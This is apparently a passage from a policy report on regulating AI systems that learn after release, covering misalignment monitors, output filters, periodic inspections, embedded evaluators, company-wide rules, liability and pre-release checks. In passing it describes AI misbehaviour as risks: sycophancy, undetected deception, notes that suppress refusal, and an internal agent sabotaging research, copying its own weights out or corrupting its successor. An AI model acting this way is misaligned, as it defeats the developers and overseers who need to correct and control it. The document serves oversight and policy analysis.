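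*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of this research, describes several reasons for caution. A probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity) becomes less accurate when researchers train it on one checkpoint and use it on another. Tools for comparing two versions can't yet reliably distinguish a new feature from an old one that the model now represents differently. Current methods also explain only part of what a model computes, so finding no sign of deception may just mean researchers looked in the wrong place.

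The survey also cautions that nearly all the evidence for early warning comes from researchers who studied a finished mechanism and then searched saved checkpoints for when it began to form. That is much easier than recognising an unfamiliar problem as it develops.

The most practical result so far comes from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026), which tracked seven directions in a model's activity, including ones for honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. At each checkpoint, the researchers ran 115 neutral prompts and read the model's internal state before it wrote an answer. On held-out datasets, the monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones.

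This monitor estimates how misaligned a model is now, so it is more a fast detector than a forecaster. It raised the alarm no later than the behavioural test in 20 of 24 dangerous runs. Nghiem and colleagues tested it mainly on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and warn that it may need recalibration if the model or training method changes. They recommend using it as an early warning that prompts developers to run more expensive behavioural tests. This seems the right role for internal checks at present, because a false alarm then leads to only one extra test.

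Developers could also try to make refusal easier to monitor. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that gives a model several refusal directions. At the end of training, after many further updates, seven or eight directions per model were still more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. But those updates were part of the same safety training, and months of learning from users might weaken the directions more.

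None of this helps much with an agent that learns only by taking notes. Its refusal mechanism always survives, but the notes may keep it from activating. A useful check would have to measure the model's internal activity while the notes are in its context.

### Are output filters enough?

Some people think testing how a system develops is unnecessary because developers already filter what their systems produce. If CodeBot writes malware, a filter can block it whether the cause was a weight update, a note or an attacker, so nobody has to track how CodeBot has changed or predict what it will become. The filter also checks every copy's answers all the time, which would be impractical for any testing programme. As long as the filter stays fixed, one test of it covers all the copies.

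This is a strong argument for harms that a filter can recognise from the text alone. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that filters will remain useful against clearly harmful outputs, and cite toxic language as an example of something learning doesn't affect. But they reply that a system may develop new abilities and habits that its filters miss or detect too late. A filter that recognises common malware may not recognise a new technique that CodeBot learned from security researchers.

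Many failures also look harmless in isolation. A medical assistant's answer may be accurate and polite but contain another patient's test results. Flattery can look like ordinary encouragement until someone reads a month of conversations. An agent can do damage through a series of permitted actions, and some may be impossible to undo by the time a filter detects a problem. Some newer monitors intervene sooner, such as *DriftGuard* (2026), which scores the risk of each retrieved memory before the agent acts, but they also work only if they can detect the danger.

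Chan says classifiers that run during use might still work for systems that learn, but doubts they would be enough on their own. A developer could reasonably rely on them alone for a narrow product whose possible harms are easy to list. The developer of a general-purpose assistant that learns separately from each user would also need to test how copies develop, if only to find out what the classifiers should detect.

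## Regular inspections, company-wide rules and the case for keeping release checks

Simulations and filters help a developer keep track of a product that learns, but a regulator still has to decide when to examine it. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that if a company updates its base model every day from millions of working sessions, there is no longer a distinct point between training and release when the model can be checked. He thinks a government that wants safety evaluations should inspect companies monthly or quarterly instead. He also thinks it would be unwise to fix a safety regime in law now, because nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year, let alone ten.

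Claims about when to inspect AI systems are separate from claims about whether to wait before legislating. A legislature could require quarterly inspections now, or it could pass no law while companies keep testing before each release.

Patel is right about timing for a model that changes with every conversation, but less so for one that learns in batches. Cursor's Composer, for example, still has a gap between training and release, though it is too short for expert red-teaming. Slow tests like that need a separate schedule, and regular calendar intervals are an obvious choice.

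### Making rules provisional

Patel reasonably worries about entrenching a bad regime. A law that required one large test before each release would already suit Composer badly. But precautionary rules don't have to be permanent, so this is mainly a reason to write the law carefully.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out how the EU should act on risks that science can't yet fully assess. It says that regulators should periodically review precautionary measures as science progresses, and amend them where necessary. It also discusses a world trade agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which lets a government with incomplete evidence restrict a product provisionally. The government must then look for the missing evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. The Commission stresses that "provisional"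 refers to the state of scientific knowledge and doesn't imply a time limit.

A similar AI law could require developers to show that the system currently in use stays within limits on a few named hazards. A regulator would decide which tests to use and how often, and would revise those details every year. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) likewise favours laws that include ways to update the rules, and warns against specifying too much. Drug regulation also developed gradually. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA's standards for reviewing drugs changed along with pharmacology and experimental methods.

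Patel's uncertainty is also a reason to start collecting evidence, most of which the developers hold. Requiring them to report how deployed systems have changed would supply some of the knowledge he says is missing, and a legislature could repeal the requirement fairly easily if it proved useless.

Provisional rules can still become permanent if nobody revisits them. A measure that lasts until the science is settled may last indefinitely, and companies that have organised themselves around it may come to defend it. Setting a date for the detailed rules to expire unless the legislature renews them would address Patel's worry better than a promise of review, although it would also give lobbyists a deadline to work towards.

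### What an inspection every 90 days would catch

Suppose a regulator inspects CodeBot every 90 days, and CodeBot starts writing malware on request on some random day. If every inspection succeeds, discovery takes 45 days on average. If each inspection catches the problem only 70% of the time, discovery takes about 84 days. With T days between inspections and a probability p that each one succeeds, the average delay is

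T/2 + T(1 − p)/p.

The first term is the wait for the next inspection, and the second is the time lost to inspections that miss the problem.

| Days between inspections | Chance that each one catches the problem | Average days until discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100% | 45 |
| 90 | 70% | 84 |
| 30 | 70% | 28 |
| 30 | 30% | 85 |
| 180 | 100% | 90 |

Some problems would last much longer than the average. If quarterly inspections each catch a given problem 70% of the time, 9% of problems get past two inspections and so last at least six months.

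The table's formula assumes that an inspection is no more likely to miss a problem if the previous one missed it. On that assumption, frequent, light inspections do well. Monthly visits that catch the problem 30% of the time find it about as quickly as quarterly visits that catch it 70% of the time, and both are faster than perfect inspections twice a year. In practice, though, inspectors who have no test for sycophancy will miss it every month. If they have a perfect test for 70% of dangerous changes and no test for the rest, they will find the 70% after half the time between visits, on average, and never find the others, however often they visit. Inspectors should therefore vary their tests between visits as well as repeating the old ones.

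Fixed dates also let a company prepare, for example by postponing a risky update or tightening a filter for the week. If the inspectors instead chose one random day in each quarter, preparing would be harder, and the average delay with perfect inspections would rise only from 45 days to 52.5.

Some changes don't last long enough for an inspector to see them. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within a week. An inspection every 90 days would have about a 6% chance of falling within any given five-day period. Inspectors therefore need to test the current model and read the company's records, including its logs of updates, complaints and rollbacks.

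However good regular inspections are, users encounter a problem before inspectors do. That may be tolerable when an assistant slowly becomes more flattering, but not when a model starts giving competent help with biological weapons, because one successful user could be enough to cause a disaster. For hazards like that, inspections can supplement a check before release but can't replace it.

### Evaluators inside the company

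Some developers already report regularly on their own risks. Anthropic's policy requires a report every three to six months. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, took part in several reviews of these reports over the previous year.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company with roughly the access of an employee. By October six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

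Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and talk to staff. This access would be especially useful for a system that learns, because an evaluator could hear about a new reward signal or a new kind of memory before it reached users. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI might have heard about the expert testers' unease over GPT-4o in time, but knowing about it would not have given the evaluator any power to delay the release.

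Six people don't have time to examine 144 checkpoints a month, but they can review how the company decides which ones to release. That would probably be a better use of their time even if they could examine every checkpoint.

Their independence is harder to secure. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture, the consulting firm that will supply another team of evaluators, and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic can also require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Apollo Research, which is preparing to do this kind of work itself, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources,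 or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legally requiring all frontier companies to have embedded evaluators. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarizes the rest of the plan. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or deployed one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.

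Several of these duties still depend on a model being new, so a law based on them would need a re-test trigger for models that learn. The embedded evaluators would not need one, because they could keep watching a system as it changed, whether or not anyone had decided it was new.

### Rules for the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies, so that the law no longer depends on what counts as a new model. The rules could cover, for example, any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and development. At regular intervals, such a company might have to disclose whether it had found major new abilities or dangerous new propensities in anything it was training, storing or deploying, and which tests it had run. Between these reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring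 a substantial gain in ability or a substantial risk of severe harm. This duty would be the same whether the company described the decision as a new model, an update or a new way of training.

Company-wide rules suit systems that learn. They could require a company to disclose its decision to move from frozen weights to daily updates, even though the model on the first day was identical to the one testers had approved. A rule about new models would not apply on that day.

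Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drugmaking and banking to explain why rules for companies sometimes work better than rules for products. A drug already on the market usually can't become more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does later, but a bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank's own processes fail. A model that its developer keeps training on users' work is more like the bank's products.

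A law that applied only to models with dangerous properties would also give developers a reason not to look for those properties. A law triggered by research spending avoids this problem, because looking for them doesn't change how much a developer spends on research.

Someone must still decide which gains are "substantial", and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that detecting and measuring new abilities will remain difficult. Their proposal removes the legal argument about when a changed model counts as a new one, but the company and the regulator still have to measure drift.

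A company could try to avoid the rules by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that an attempt would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

They have more trouble with dangerous models made by companies or people who spend too little to be covered, and say they have no very good answer. Learning after release widens this gap. Anyone could own an open-weight model that edits itself, like the one in Fan and colleagues' experiment.

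Wilf-Townsend raises a different problem. AI developers are a convenient target for regulation today because they know the most about their models and control what the models can do. If users can make lasting changes to a model by using it, they gain some of that control, but the developers keep most of the expertise. Rules about how a company builds its models would then miss some of the changes that matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan's reports would cover models that a company is deploying, so they could include learning on the company's own servers but would not cover a copy that learns on a customer's computer.

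Patel gives a reason to expect fewer private copies than this suggests. A server runs a set of weights efficiently only when it handles thousands of requests at once. A large company could send that many requests to its own version, but a person with their own weights might need more than 100 times as much computation for each answer. Weight learning might therefore produce a separate version for each large organisation rather than for each user, which would be far easier to inspect. Patel points out that small add-ons to shared weights could avoid much of this extra computation, and written notes avoid all of it.

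### Systems, agents and clouds

Companies that build on other companies' models can also change what those models do. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) study improvements that don't come from training the base model. Sources of these non-model gains include letting a model compute for longer before it answers and giving it better tools, restricted data or restricted equipment. In one example, a model with 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models once it could use more computation for each answer. Goemans and colleagues expect continual learning to become another source of such gains, and suggest three kinds of rules in addition to those for models and developers.

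| Rules for | What they could require | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | A company that makes a model much more capable by building on it must test the result | Finding such companies among a very large number |
| Agents | Limits on what an agent can access, and an ID that links the agent to its actions | Testing how many agents behave together |
| Clouds | Companies that rent out computing power must identify customers and look for signs of misuse | Privacy, cost and confidential work |

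Rules for systems would cover a product like Composer well, because Cursor is best placed to determine what its own training changed. But most products built on language models don't extend what the models can do, and Goemans and colleagues see little point in requiring their providers to test for catastrophic risks.

An agent ID would help investigators connect an action to the agent that took it. For a persistent agent, the ID would be of limited use unless the operator also kept old versions of the agent's notes.

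Cloud rules look weakest for systems that learn. A cloud company might notice a customer using far more computation than usual, but a model that edits itself on one GPU would not stand out, and an agent's notes require almost no computation. Reading customers' data would reveal more, but Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be lawful or commercially viable. They propose software that would keep records for inspection only when it found strong signs of a particular misuse, such as work on a pathogen, so it would miss gradual drift in an office assistant.

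Goemans and colleagues concede that rules for companies can become box-ticking, and that licences may favour established companies over new ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold avoids part of this problem by exempting small companies. Rules for systems would not necessarily exempt them, since a small company can build a very capable product on someone else's model. Several layers of rules could also spread regulators' few experts too thinly. Most contributors to the Goemans paper work at Google DeepMind, whose burden might fall if other companies did more of the testing. However, Google also runs a large cloud business that the cloud rules would affect.

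### Who is liable when a tool learns to discriminate?

Courts will also have to deal with harm that no inspection prevented. In Wilf-Townsend's example of the insurance agent whose AI tool learns to discriminate, the developer of the underlying model took effective precautions against racial discrimination. A software company then retrained the model for the insurance industry and sold the resulting tool.

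The developer knows the most about the model but may know nothing about this tool or how the agent used it. The software company chose to adapt a general model to an industry where discrimination is a known risk. Wilf-Townsend leaves open whether the agent or one of the companies should be liable.

One way to divide liability is to ask who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Suppose 5,000 insurance agents use the tool, each with a separate copy. The software company could design a test for discrimination for $200,000 and run it on every copy for $20 each, a total of $300,000. If each insurance agent hired a consultant for $5,000 instead, the total would be $25 million. On these figures the software company should bear most of the liability, because that would give it a strong reason to run the test.

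The answer depends on the facts. If the tool runs on the insurance agent's own computer and the agent refuses to let the company test it, the agent should take on more of the risk. An agent who ignores a warning or sets out to make the tool discriminate has an even weaker excuse. The developer could also share the liability if it wrongly told customers that its precautions would survive retraining.

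Whoever is liable, the client has to prove what happened. The tool may have changed several times since it set her premium, so testing it today might not reveal any discrimination. She would need a snapshot of the tool from that date, which companies may not keep unless the law requires it. She would also need to suspect discrimination, which is hard when she sees only her own premium. The software company could compare thousands of premiums and notice a pattern.

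Liability works best alongside inspections. It gives companies a reason to look for problems between visits, but it depends on someone discovering the harm and on the defendant being able to pay. Wilf-Townsend doubts that liability would always deter people who deliberately misuse a model, because they may be hard to catch or lack the money to compensate victims.

### The case for keeping release checks

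A model's starting abilities limit what later changes can achieve. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that many of the best-known non-model gains were achieved with models at or near the frontier. One example is Big Sleep, a Google system that combined a language model with programming tools and found a previously unknown software flaw. The smaller models in Fan and colleagues' experiment failed to improve themselves. A model that is nowhere near able to help with a biological weapon at release is unlikely to gain that ability from six months of office work.

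Testers can also try out some of the later changes in advance by fine-tuning the model, connecting it to tools and giving it a large memory, then seeing what it does. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), says that removing a model's safeguards can cost as little as $200. That is alarming, but it also means that testers can afford to remove them before a customer does.

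A regulator has the most power before release. Carpenter and Ezell argue that mandatory testing works partly because the regulator can refuse approval. A company that must satisfy a regulator stricter than itself has a reason to run more tests. It also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because it will have to return with its next product. After release, an inspector has to persuade the company to withdraw something that millions of people already rely on.

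For models with public weights, the check before release may be the only one that can prevent harm. Anyone can copy the weights once they are online, so an inspector who finds a danger later can warn people but can't recall the copies.

Some prominent critics of relying on release checks still want to keep them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) calls testing before deployment likely necessary but insufficient on its own.

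These arguments are strong, but the first weakens as base models improve, because a limit on what a model can become is reassuring only while it is well below a dangerous level of ability. Goemans and colleagues add that cheaper and better models let more people reach such a level, even if the most advanced abilities still require the newest model.

Advance testing also misses some changes made after release. Long before models learned in use, customers were fine-tuning them and connecting them to tools. But somebody had to decide to make each of those changes, and testers could imitate the most likely ones. Release checks miss more when a system learns in use, because it can change in every copy without anyone deciding that it should.

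### Risks before release

A check before public release can also come too late. METR points out that someone could steal a model's weights, or an employee could misuse the model, before the public knows it exists. An AI agent working inside the company could also sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a misaligned model might corrupt its successor. It says some recent incidents arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version couldn't have caught them.

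A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. Patel says that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but did not release it to the public until June. A government that tested the model only shortly before release would have done so after Anthropic's staff had already used it for about four months.

Amodei's proposed law would move the check to the start of internal use, which would help. Anthropic also now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research aimed at making later models more capable. But a model that learns from the company's engineers will change after an internal check, just as CodeBot changes after a public one. It may also change faster, since its users are doing some of the hardest work in the field. Inspections therefore need to cover the models the company uses internally as well as those it sells.

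### The reward for releasing early

If models learn mainly from their users, each month of testing before release delays that learning by a month. Patel expects companies to release their best models sooner as a result.

Suppose company A finishes a model that scores 100 for usefulness, and company B finishes one that scores 95. Both models gain two points for each month of public use. Company B releases its model immediately, while company A spends four months on safety tests. When company A releases its model at 100, company B's model has reached 103. If both continue to learn at the same rate, company A never catches up. Company A would lose its lead with any delay longer than two and a half months.

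The pressure was probably weaker in 2026 than the example suggests. Cursor's measured gains from live training were only a few per cent, and a company can learn from its own staff while it tests. But Patel expects the most popular models to learn fastest, because they get the most feedback. If he is right, company A would fall further behind each month.

Releasing in stages would reduce the loss. Company A could give its model to a few thousand customers who agreed to close monitoring, and let the model learn from them while the slower tests continued. This would expose some people to an incompletely tested system, but far fewer than a full release would.

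A waiting period that applied to everyone would deal with the competition more directly. If both companies had to wait four months, company A could test carefully and keep its five-point lead. Amodei similarly argues for legislation over voluntary promises, because a single company that doesn't follow them can put the public at risk. A national law still wouldn't cover foreign companies or people who train open models at home, and they could use the four months to learn.
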